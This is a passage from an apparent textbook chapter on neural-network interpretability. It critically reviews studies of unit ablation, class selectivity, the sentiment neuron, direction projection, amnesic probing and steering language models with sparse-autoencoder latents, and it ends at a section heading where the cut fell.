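If selectivity were a sign of importance, removing highly selective units should do more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed one unit at a time, measured the rise in loss on test images, and compared this rise with the unit's class selectivity index.

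In the network for digits, Morcos and colleagues found almost no relation between how selective a unit was and how much damage removing it did. The rank correlation was 0.095, where 1 would mean that the more selective of two units always did more damage. Many highly selective units had hardly any effect. For CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relation in the later ones. In the ImageNet classifier, too, selective units were no more important than less selective ones. The results were similar when they replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, so the index's bias against units with information about many classes doesn't explain them.

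Other experiments in the same paper supported this finding. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations, made units less class-selective but raised their mutual information with the class. It also made networks more robust to losing units. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying networks through such units "may be misleading". They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general. A unit that detects fur or vertical edges may respond to many classes and so have a low selectivity index, even though it is very selective for that feature.

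Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can sharply lower accuracy on particular classes, but that the average over all classes had hidden this. They studied classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in a Places classifier fires on beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. A drop of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

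More than half of the units in the same layer as the bed unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units tended to lower overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but lowered accuracy more on the class most affected.

A unit can matter a lot to a few classes and still have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose removing one unit from a network lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of two classes and nowhere else, while removing another lowers it by 1 point on all 365 classes. The average loss is 0.11 points for the first unit and 1 point for the second. The second unit therefore looks about nine times as important overall, even though removing the first does twenty times as much damage on those two classes.

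The largest drop in any class is a biased measure, however, because the largest of 365 numbers will be fairly large by chance. Suppose an ablation randomly corrected the network's answer on 2% of pictures and made it wrong on another 2%. With 200 test pictures per class, as in Places, the worst-hit class would still typically lose about 4 points. With 50 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would lose about 10. The drops of 15, 23 and 50 points are too large to arise this way, and they occur in classes where beds or waterfalls are common, which is further evidence against chance. A drop of 10 points in an unexpected ImageNet class would be much weaker evidence.

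Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 percentage points on average after five removals, and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference. Selecting the most damaging unit each time exaggerates the effect somewhat, for the same reason as before, but the gap between selected and random units is very wide.

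The class that suffers when a unit is removed is not always the unit's preferred class, as Leavitt and Morcos point out. This is to be expected if units detect features that several classes share. The Places dataset has no "bed" class, so the index can only describe the bed unit through kinds of room. Removing the unit can confirm that the classifier needs it to recognise youth hostels, but can't show whether it responds to beds or to something else found there, such as pillows.

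### Training networks to be less selective

An ablation tests a network that has already learned to work with the unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit to begin with. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective to

loss = usual classification loss − *α* × average selectivity index

Training minimizes the loss, so a negative *α* penalizes class-selective units and a positive one rewards them. The researchers trained several kinds of image classifier this way, with 20 runs for each setting. They excluded the output layer because it has to be class-selective.

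In one network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect test accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. In another network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 points. Raising selectivity made every network perform worse.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved class selectivity from individual neurons to directions in activation space. They looked for the most class-selective directions they could find, and concluded that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too. So image classifiers can do well with hidden layers that have little class selectivity in either individual neurons or directions.

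But this doesn't contradict the ablations by Zhou and colleagues. The classifiers trained with the penalty show that other solutions exist, but not which solution an ordinary classifier has learned. The bed unit suggests that an ordinary classifier does rely on some selective units. Class selectivity may also be the wrong kind of selectivity to study. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Ukita (2018) in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

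It is odd that networks learn class-selective units if they can work without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation by tracking selectivity in ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, over 90 training passes through ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

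Ranadive and colleagues removed units from most to least selective at several points in training and compared the damage with that from removing units at random. In most of the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more damage at the start of training than later, but even at the start it did less damage than removing random units. Selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last group of layers, where they did so throughout training. The claim that selective units are most important early in training is therefore true only when they are compared with selective units later in training.

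The stronger evidence comes from penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty from the start of training made the network significantly less accurate. The same penalty made little difference if it began after any of the first five passes through the training data, so the first pass appears critical. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early in training, the network behaves almost like a single linear layer, and later layers use class signals from earlier ones as a crude shortcut. They call this speculation, and they don't know how the early selectivity helps.

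A simpler explanation is that adding any strong term to the training objective disrupts the first stage of training. A weak penalty on selectivity did no noticeable harm even from the start, and strongly *rewarding* selectivity in the first few passes also made the network much worse. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that ordinary training finds roughly the right amount of selectivity. Their results fit that conclusion, but would look much the same if the size of the added term were the problem. An equally strong penalty on some property unrelated to classes would be a good control.

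### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective neuron in a language model came from a network trained only to predict the next character of text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained it for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had one layer of 4,096 units, which updated their values after each character. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the units' values at the end of each review. A penalty on the size of the classifier's weights pushed most of them to zero, and one unit had a much larger weight than the others.

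That unit's values on IMDB film reviews formed two clusters, one for each sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

That doesn't follow. The result shows that the other 4,095 units add little to this one, but they might contain nearly the same information themselves. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked by training classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron on four sets of reviews:

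| Reviews | All units | All but the sentiment neuron | Only the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron never lowered performance by more than 0.7 points, and the other units together always did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets beat the sentiment neuron on the film review sentences. Information about sentiment was clearly spread widely through the network.

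They also say that the neuron hinders the classifier in some cases, because accuracy on the film review sentences rose when they removed it. But the rise was only 0.11 points, or about two sentences in a test set of around 1,800. When they removed each of the other neurons in turn, the best result was 92.15%, about seven sentences better than using all the units. The best of more than 4,000 attempts would probably be a few sentences better by luck alone.

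Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the inputs of a new classifier and retrained that classifier, but they left the neuron intact in the language model itself. In this kind of network, each unit's value also feeds into the other units when the next character arrives, so the sentiment neuron could have passed its information to hundreds of other units before the classifier read any of them. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the network needs its sentiment neuron, though people often cite it as evidence that the network doesn't.

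To test whether the language model relies on the neuron, a researcher would hold the neuron at its average value while the model processes text, and measure how much worse it predicts the next characters. The effect should be largest in words such as "loved" or "returned", where sentiment helps prediction. Radford and colleagues instead fixed the neuron at a high or low value while the model generated reviews, and the sentiment of the reviews changed. This is good evidence that the model's output depends on the neuron, even though a classifier does not need it.

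Removing a unit without retraining tests whether the existing network relies on it. If researchers retrain part of the network after the ablation, they are instead testing whether the remaining units contain enough information for the retrained part to perform the task.

### Why removing a unit may change nothing

Suppose a researcher ablates a unit in a running network, retrains nothing and finds no effect. The obvious conclusion is that the network doesn't use the unit. But each of the following made-up networks depends on unit *a* to recognise cats, and none of them changes its output for a cat when *a* is set to zero:

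| Reason | How the network works | Output for a cat, before and after | What would reveal the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | *a* and *b* are both 1 for cats and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if either of them is 1. | 1 and 1 | Removing *a* and *b* together |
| Compensation | *a* and *c* are both 1 for cats and 0 otherwise. A later unit computes *b* = ReLU(*c* − *a*), and the output is *a* + *b*. | 1 and 1 | Recording *b* during the ablation |
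| Unnatural activation | *a* is 3 for cats and 2 otherwise. The output is ReLU(*a* − 2) + ReLU(1 − *a*). | 1 and 1 | Setting *a* to 2 instead of 0 |

A redundant unit works all the time, so recordings can at least suggest which units might be copies of one another. A compensating unit, however, is inactive until something goes wrong, as in the second network, where *b* is 0 on every normal input. A researcher who looked only at normal recordings would think *b* was dead.

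The third network has a term, ReLU(1 − *a*), that is always 0 in normal use because *a* never falls below 2, so training never constrained what the term does when it is active. Setting *a* to 0 activates it, and the network then answers "cat" for every picture. A researcher who tests only cat pictures therefore sees no change, while testing only dog pictures gives nothing but wrong answers, and neither result reveals much about how the network normally works. Setting *a* to 2, its normal value when no cat is present, shows that the network does rely on *a*, because the output for cat pictures falls to 0.

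Redundancy is common, and some training methods encourage it. Dropout, for example, switches off a random share of units at each step of training. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could stay accurate under dropout by copying information into just enough units. They trained networks with dropout on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped during training. Beyond that point, they were much more sensitive to further removals than networks trained on correct labels. Removing a single unit from such a network would give the impression that it didn't depend on any particular unit.

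Removing several units at once helps account for redundancy, and it can change the conclusion. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed that selective units seem unimportant when removed one at a time, but found signs that selectivity is beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively. But when Ranadive and colleagues removed units cumulatively, selective units still mattered less than random ones in most layers. So redundancy doesn't fully explain why class-selective units often seem unimportant.

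Oskin's model shows that removing parts of a network separately can understate their combined importance. Removing the special neurons from one layer at a time and adding up the damage gives about 3.5 nats, but removing them from all 12 layers at once does 5.16 nats of damage. The special neurons in some layers evidently compensate when those in others are removed, so their full importance shows only when they are removed together. No one can test every group of units, though. The network with the sentiment neuron has more than 8 million pairs of units, and a feature might have dozens of copies.

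### Removing a direction instead of a neuron

If many neurons carry the same feature, a researcher can try to remove what they have in common. Let *d* be a direction with length 1 and *x* the activations of a layer. The activation of the direction is *x* · *d*, and subtracting that much of the direction gives

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *d*) *d*

For example, if *x* = (5, 0) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8), the direction's activation is 3 and *x*′ is (3.2, −2.4). The new activations have no component along *d*, and their components at right angles to *d* are unchanged. Researchers call this *projecting out* the direction.

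Suppose ten neurons each contribute 0.3 along a direction *d*, and a later neuron fires whenever the total is above 1. Removing one of the ten lowers the total from 3 to 2.7, so the later neuron still fires. Projecting out *d* lowers the total to 0, whichever neurons contributed to it, so the later neuron stops firing.

Oskin found a similar contrast in the first layer of his model, where one neuron distinguishes function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing this neuron's output changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. But projecting the whole function-word direction out of the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction, and the increase was 1.6 times as large at function words as elsewhere. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the corresponding figures were 228 and 4.2.

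He concludes that researchers working on redundant networks should remove directions rather than single neurons, since they will otherwise underestimate how much a feature matters. His results support that advice, but they come from one small model with an unusual kind of layer, and ratios such as 148 depend heavily on the comparison. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, and activations may vary very little along most of them. Removing a random direction would then do almost nothing, while removing any direction with a lot of variation would seem important. A stricter control would use directions with as much variation as the one being tested. The concentration of damage at function words and sentence boundaries is harder to dismiss, because a general disruption shouldn't depend on the feature's name.

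*Amnesic probing*, a method from Elazar and colleagues (2021), applies the same idea to features that a probe has found. The aim is to test whether later layers use a property, such as a word's part of speech, once a linear probe has shown that they could:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from a layer's activations.
2. Project out the direction that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, project out its direction as well, and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing.
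4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure how much its predictions change.
5. Compare this with the change after removing the same number of random directions.

The repetition in step 3 is necessary because a network may store a property along several directions, just as it may store it in several neurons. Step 5 is necessary because removing dozens of directions also removes a lot of other information. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property poorly predicted how much the language model's predictions worsened when that property was removed. A property can be easy to read but have little effect on the network's output, like the class signals in many selective units.

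This method can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the network doesn't need a property, for two reasons. First, a linear probe can miss information that a later layer could use. In the exclusive-or example, the probe can't extract the answer from the two bits, so the procedure would stop before removing anything. Second, later layers may compensate by recomputing the property from other information.

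Correlated features cause the opposite mistake. If most ripe apples are red, a probe for ripeness will partly detect redness, and projecting out the probe's direction will remove some information about colour. A network that uses only colour would then do worse, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it relies on ripeness. The researcher should train the probe on apples whose ripeness and colour vary independently, and check that colour is still readable after the ablation.

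### A unit's activity and its contribution

Even when ablating a unit has an effect, the effect may not be proportional to the unit's activation. Suppose the activation *a* is 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four inputs, and the only neuron that receives it computes ReLU(*a* − 3), which gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. Zeroing the unit changes nothing on the first three inputs, even though the unit fires on all of them. If the downstream neuron computes ReLU(2 − *a*) instead, zeroing the unit raises that neuron's value by 1, 2, 2 and 2. The unit's contribution is now negative, and its size stops growing after the second input.

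A third possibility is that one later neuron adds the unit's activation to the output while another subtracts the same amount. The unit is then active, but its overall contribution is zero on every input. The researcher would have to measure the two neurons separately to find that the unit has any effect.

Fakhar and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, argue that this is a general problem for neuroscience as well as for artificial networks. In simple examples and artificial neural networks, they found that a unit's recorded activity was not generally informative about its causal contribution, because later parts of the network transform the activity. In the examples above, the four activations alone are not enough to tell which input the unit matters for, or whether it raises or lowers the output, because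 both depend on how later parts of the network use its activity.

Their method removes units in many combinations rather than one at a time, which also helps with redundancy. A standard summary of such results is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the difference a unit makes over every order in which the units could be added to the network. In the redundant cat network, *a* raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes before *b*, and makes no difference if it comes after. Both orders count equally, so *a* and *b* each get a value of ½, whereas removing either one alone would suggest that it contributes nothing. The number of combinations doubles with every additional unit, so for a large network a researcher can only estimate the average from a sample of them.

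A Shapley value of ½ doesn't mean that *a* is necessary, since the network works perfectly without it. Whether a unit is necessary depends on which other units are present. The bed unit is necessary for recognising some youth hostels in one classifier with all its other units in place, but another classifier trained on the same photographs might have three bed units and perform almost as well without any one of them. The ablation also doesn't establish which property of the pictures matters, because it removes the unit's response to everything. If the bed unit also fires on sofas, the classifier loses both signals.

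Zero ablation also has no effect on inputs where the unit's activation is already zero. For example, the bed unit may be at zero on a photograph of an empty room, so ablating it there can't show whether the classifier would output "bedroom" if the unit were active. To find that out, the researcher has to increase the unit's activation.

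## Strengthening a unit to see what it changes in the output

Radford and colleagues strengthened the sentiment neuron by fixing its activation at a high value. Researchers now strengthen units mostly by steering language models along a unit's direction. The results let them describe a unit by what it makes the model write as well as by what makes it fire, and the two descriptions often differ.

### Choosing the unit, the strength and the positions

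Suppose a latent fires on mentions of coffee, and a researcher wants to know whether it also makes a language model write about coffee. The researcher picks a neutral prompt, such as "My favourite drink is", a strength *s*, and the token positions to change, which may be all of them or only the last. The researcher then replaces the activations *x* at those positions with *x* + *s d*, where *d* is the direction the latent adds to the activations when it fires. The later layers run as usual and give each possible next token a score, called its *logit*. The model converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum.

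In this made-up example, only three drinks are possible, and each unit of strength adds 2 to the logit of "coffee" and 1 to that of "tea":

| Strength | Logits (wine, tea, coffee) | Wine | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2, 1.5, 1 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 9% | 24% | 67% |

At a strength of 0.5, "coffee" is twice as likely as before, but a model that always writes the most likely token still writes "wine". At a strength of 1, a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities is as likely to write "tea" as "coffee". Probabilities can therefore reveal effects that don't show up in a single text. Longer texts still help show whether the model stays coherent. The researcher should also try several prompts and steer with randomly chosen latents, to see how much any push of that size changes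 the output.

With an SAE, researchers often *clamp* a latent instead, setting its activation to a chosen value *c*. If the activation was *a*, this is the same as steering with strength *c* − *a*, as long as they keep the part of the network's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If they drop that part, the SAE's errors also change the output, and the fair comparison is with a run that uses the unaltered reconstruction.

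### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In the best-known example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained an SAE with about 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fired on descriptions of the bridge in other languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers clamped the latent to ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

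Templeton and colleagues took such results as compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the latents. They had chosen the labels by looking only at inputs on which the latents fire, then steered on prompts where the latents were inactive. Steering therefore tested the labels in a new situation, where they could have failed. The bridge label's success is good evidence that the later layers respond to this direction in a way related to the bridge.

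The demonstration shows much less about the latent's normal role. Claude doesn't claim to be a bridge when someone asks about San Francisco, so the latent never has its most striking effect in ordinary use. The result also doesn't show that the model needs the latent to talk about the bridge, since other latents might be enough. The researchers chose this latent and three others because they were easy to interpret, and warn that the four are not representative.

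Another latent in the same study gives better evidence. It fires on many kinds of error in computer code, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Clamping it to a large positive value on correct code made the model invent an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the fault. The second test changes the latent on an input where it normally fires, so it shows more about what the latent does there. But an SAE latent is never negative on its own, so setting it to zero would have been a cleaner test.

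### Describing a unit by what it promotes

The bridge latent's label came from inputs, but it also predicted the latent's effect on the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested how often input-based labels predict this effect. They also proposed two ways to write descriptions based on that effect.

*Vocabulary projection* uses the last step of the language model, which multiplies the final activations by a matrix *W*_U to get the logits. It applies that step directly to the unit's direction:

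*w* = *W*_U LayerNorm(*d*)

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies just before the matrix. The highest values in *w* belong to the tokens that the direction would promote most if it reached the end of the network unchanged. Calculating *w* takes only one multiplication, but it leaves out the effects of later layers.

The *token change* method includes the effect of the later layers. The researchers run 32 random passages through the model twice, the second time with the unit clamped to a high value, and list the tokens whose logits changed most on average. In both methods, GPT-4o mini turns the list into a description.

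Gur-Arieh and colleagues put every description through two tests. For the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should make the unit fire and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers generated texts while steering the unit, and did the same with two random units. A language model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the percentages of descriptions that passed:

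| Basis of the description | Gemma 2 latents: input | Output | Llama 3.1 latents: input | Output | Llama 3.1 neurons: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate the unit most | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three, from the combined raw data | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
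| All three descriptions joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Descriptions based on activating inputs beat both output-based methods on every input test, but did worse on the output test for the Gemma latents and the Llama neurons. The Llama latents are an exception to this pattern, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues present as holding for all their models. For these latents, the activation-based descriptions did as well as token change on the output test and clearly better than vocabulary projection.

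Combining the methods usually worked best, because the inputs that activate a unit can differ from the outputs it promotes. One latent fires on text about bidding and business competition, but the tokens it promotes are forms of "war". A description must mention both to pass both the input and output tests. Together, the inputs and promoted tokens suggest that the latent promotes "war" in competitive settings, as in "bidding war" or "trade war". A manual comparison covered 100 latents, each with one description based on activating inputs and another based on vocabulary projection. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23% they covered different aspects of the latent that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for 13% they had no clear connection.

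Combining the methods' raw data gave better results on the input test, while joining their finished descriptions gave better results on the output test. Combining methods did not always help, since vocabulary projection alone had the highest output score for the Llama neurons, though by only about a point.

Output-based lists can also help to find inputs that activate a latent. Some latents look dead because they never fire on the text that researchers recorded. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such latents and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. Among latents that read the activations passed between layers, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those that read activations inside the layers. However, both methods describe effects in terms of tokens, so they may work poorly for a unit that tracks something like a word's position in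 the text.

### Input scores and output scores

If inputs and effects differ this often, someone who wants to steer a model shouldn't choose latents by their activating examples alone. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each latent two scores, both based on the top 20 tokens in its vocabulary projection. For the *input score*, they take the token with the highest activation in each of up to 100 sentences on which the latent fires, then calculate the share of those tokens that are among the 20.

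For the *output score*, they give the model the prompt "In my experience,", steer strongly with the latent, and find the token among the 20 that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p*, and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens, they calculate

(1 − *r*/|*V*|) *p*

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. The vocabulary is so large that the bracket is nearly 1 for any likely token, so the score is close to the rise in that token's probability.

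Among 100 random latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have low input scores and high output scores, and in between both scores were low. A single latent rarely scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect on the topic, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a higher strength the model wrote only "hair hair hair".

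A few latents score high on both, but they may be less useful for steering than their output scores suggest. For example, the top token of one is "contact", but steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Latents like this seem to promote what normally follows their top token rather than the token itself.

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts successful steering by counting how many of a latent's 20 tokens appeared in steered texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. The test is partly circular because the output score and the count both measure whether steering produces the same 20 tokens, though on different prompts.

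AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model judges whether each text mentions the intended concept, is fluent and follows the instructions. SAEs had scored only 0.191 and 0.140 for two layers of the larger Gemma model. After removing latents with output scores below 0.1, Arad and colleagues got 0.546 and 0.470, and they report a two- to threefold improvement. But their own run without any filter scored 0.293 and 0.387. Selection by output score therefore accounts for gains of about 86% and 21%, and the rest comes from differences between their run and the published one. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07, far above any of these results.

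*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also supports the general advice not to select by activity alone. It reports, across several tasks and steering methods, that picking the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to produce that behaviour. In the tests on four language models described earlier, gradients predicted small steering effects far better than such correlations did.

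### A coffee latent that fires on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's experiments using Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs for all 32 layers, and reproduced the basic results. A latent in layer 18 fires on coffee in English, German and Japanese. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas without steering and about coffee when this latent was strengthened.

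A different latent, in layer 29, has the automatic description "references to coffee" but also fires on "coffin". Given a prompt about five people at a funeral who "lowered the", the unsteered model continued with "coffin", while steering the latent with a coefficient of −20 made the model write words like "casket" instead. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the latent stands for the letters "coff", and that such cases undermine the claim that SAEs find human concepts. The case does count against that claim, but it also shows that steering worked, because its effects match the latent's firing and only the description is wrong.

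The study found that steering depends heavily on three things:

- **Layer.** Steering worked best in the middle of the network. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it did little.
- **Strength.** A latent for the health effects of coffee made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5. At 6 it named hot tea first, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. Other latents had no visible effect below 10.
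- **Context.** A latent for sadness turned even cheerful prompts melancholy, as its description predicts. But a latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird, at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10 alike.

The finding about layers seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who found the highest output scores in late layers, probably because the two groups measure strength differently. Ronge and colleagues multiply the latent's direction by a fixed coefficient. They also observed that activations grow in deeper layers, so the same coefficient makes a smaller relative change there. Arad and colleagues scale the change by the largest activation of any latent on the prompt, which compensates for this growth. Arad and colleagues also count particular tokens, while Ronge and colleagues judge whole texts by eye.

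Some of the apparent fragility may arise because the model chooses tokens partly at random. A tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. The researchers call this unexpected, but they show only one text for each setting. As in the drinks example, the latent may have made "tennis" more likely at 1 even though the model happened to choose another word. Comparing the probability of "tennis" at each setting would settle this.

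These are selected examples, as Ronge and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show how common such failures are. The researchers argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people plan to rely on steering for safety, which is a reasonable standard for a safety mechanism. Someone trying to understand one latent would do better to test it at several strengths and on several prompts before naming it.

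### States that the network never reaches by itself

A more basic objection to strong steering is that it may put the network in a state it never reaches in practice. Suppose a latent's activation *a* never exceeds 2, and the only later neuron that takes it as input computes ReLU(*a* − 5) and raises the logit of "coffee". Clamping the latent to 20 makes the model write about coffee, even though the latent never affects the output at its normal activations. The Golden Gate demonstration is open to this objection because it clamped the feature to ten times its highest recorded activation.

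The objection matters a great deal to anyone who cites steering as evidence of what a latent does in ordinary use, but less to someone who only wants to control the model. If clamping a latent reliably keeps a chatbot polite, that person doesn't need to know whether the latent normally has that effect.

One answer is to limit how much the output changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose their strengths so that the steered model's probabilities differed from the original ones by a fixed amount, which they measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

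*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities of token *i* in the two versions of the model. The paper used target divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. In the drinks example, a strength of 1 gives a divergence of about 0.27, so these are noticeable but moderate changes. Fixing the divergence keeps the text readable and makes comparisons between latents fairer, but it limits the change in the output, not the change inside the network. A latent with almost no influence would need an enormous activation to reach 0.25, and the latent with the ReLU(*a* − 5) neuron would pass the test at an activation it never has.

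The researcher can test this more directly by staying within the latent's recorded range. If its activation normally lies between 0 and 2, the researcher can clamp it at several values up to 2 and plot the change in the probability of "coffee". If the probability already rises in that range, stronger steering only magnifies an existing effect. If it starts to rise only above 5, the effect isn't evidence of what the latent does in ordinary use. Changes within the normal range may be too small to alter the text, which is another reason to record probabilities.

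Even a normal activation can be unnatural in its context. In text about the Golden Gate Bridge, latents for San Francisco and other landmarks are probably active too. Raising only the bridge latent on a prompt about groceries creates a combination of activations that may never have occurred in the network before. The safest tests therefore start from inputs on which the latent already fires, and either raise it a little or remove it. These tests show what the latent contributes where it normally fires, but not what it would do elsewhere.

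### Whether a latent has the same effect everywhere

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to thousands of latents. They removed one latent at a time on up to 64 inputs where it was active and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed. Removing a given latent always changes the layer's activations along the same direction, but the effect on the logits can vary because later layers process that change together with the rest of the text.

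To measure how much a latent's effect varies between inputs, researchers scale the list of logit changes for each input, *v*ᵢ, to length 1 and average the dot product *v*ᵢ · *v*ₖ over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if the latent shifts the logits in the same direction every time, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. When no single direction fits, they test for other simple patterns, such as effects that are all combinations of a few directions.

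The study compares two groups of latents from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. *Value-like* latents are connected with fixed facts, in this case the countries that cities belong to. *Pointer-like* latents are active during operations on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier or applying an invented rule. In both groups, a single consistent direction was rare:

| Group | Latents with enough data | One consistent direction |
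|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | 239 | 3 (1.3%) |
| Value-like | 10,632 | 25 (0.2%) |

Some latents are counted more than once in the 239 because they were active in several tasks. The groups differed more in the other patterns. Between 14% and 36% of value-like latents, depending on the type of SAE, had effects mostly within a few directions, compared with three of the pointer-like latents.

The model's accuracy can depend heavily on the pointer-like latents. In one task, the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words, and the model has to give the right label for a new list. Removing nine pointer-like latents together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the pointer-like latents' effects vary so much because a latent that helps to copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt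 and "car" in another. Its function can therefore stay the same while its effect on the logits changes.

The measure may be stricter than most people need for the value-like latents. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that removing a latent always lowers the logit of "France" by 1, and also changes the other logits by a vector of length 2 that points in an unrelated direction each time. The average similarity is then only 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, even though the effect on "France" is always the same. That latent may be good enough for someone who wants to steer towards France, as long as the side effects do no harm.

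The value-like group may also not fit its name well. For one of the SAEs, the selection procedure picked 12,900 of about 65,000 latents, and it seems unlikely that a fifth of all latents are about countries. Many latents in both groups fitted none of the patterns that the researchers tested for, and the results cover only one layer of one model. Still, the results are a good reason not to generalise from steering on a single prompt.

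### An agent that describes both ends

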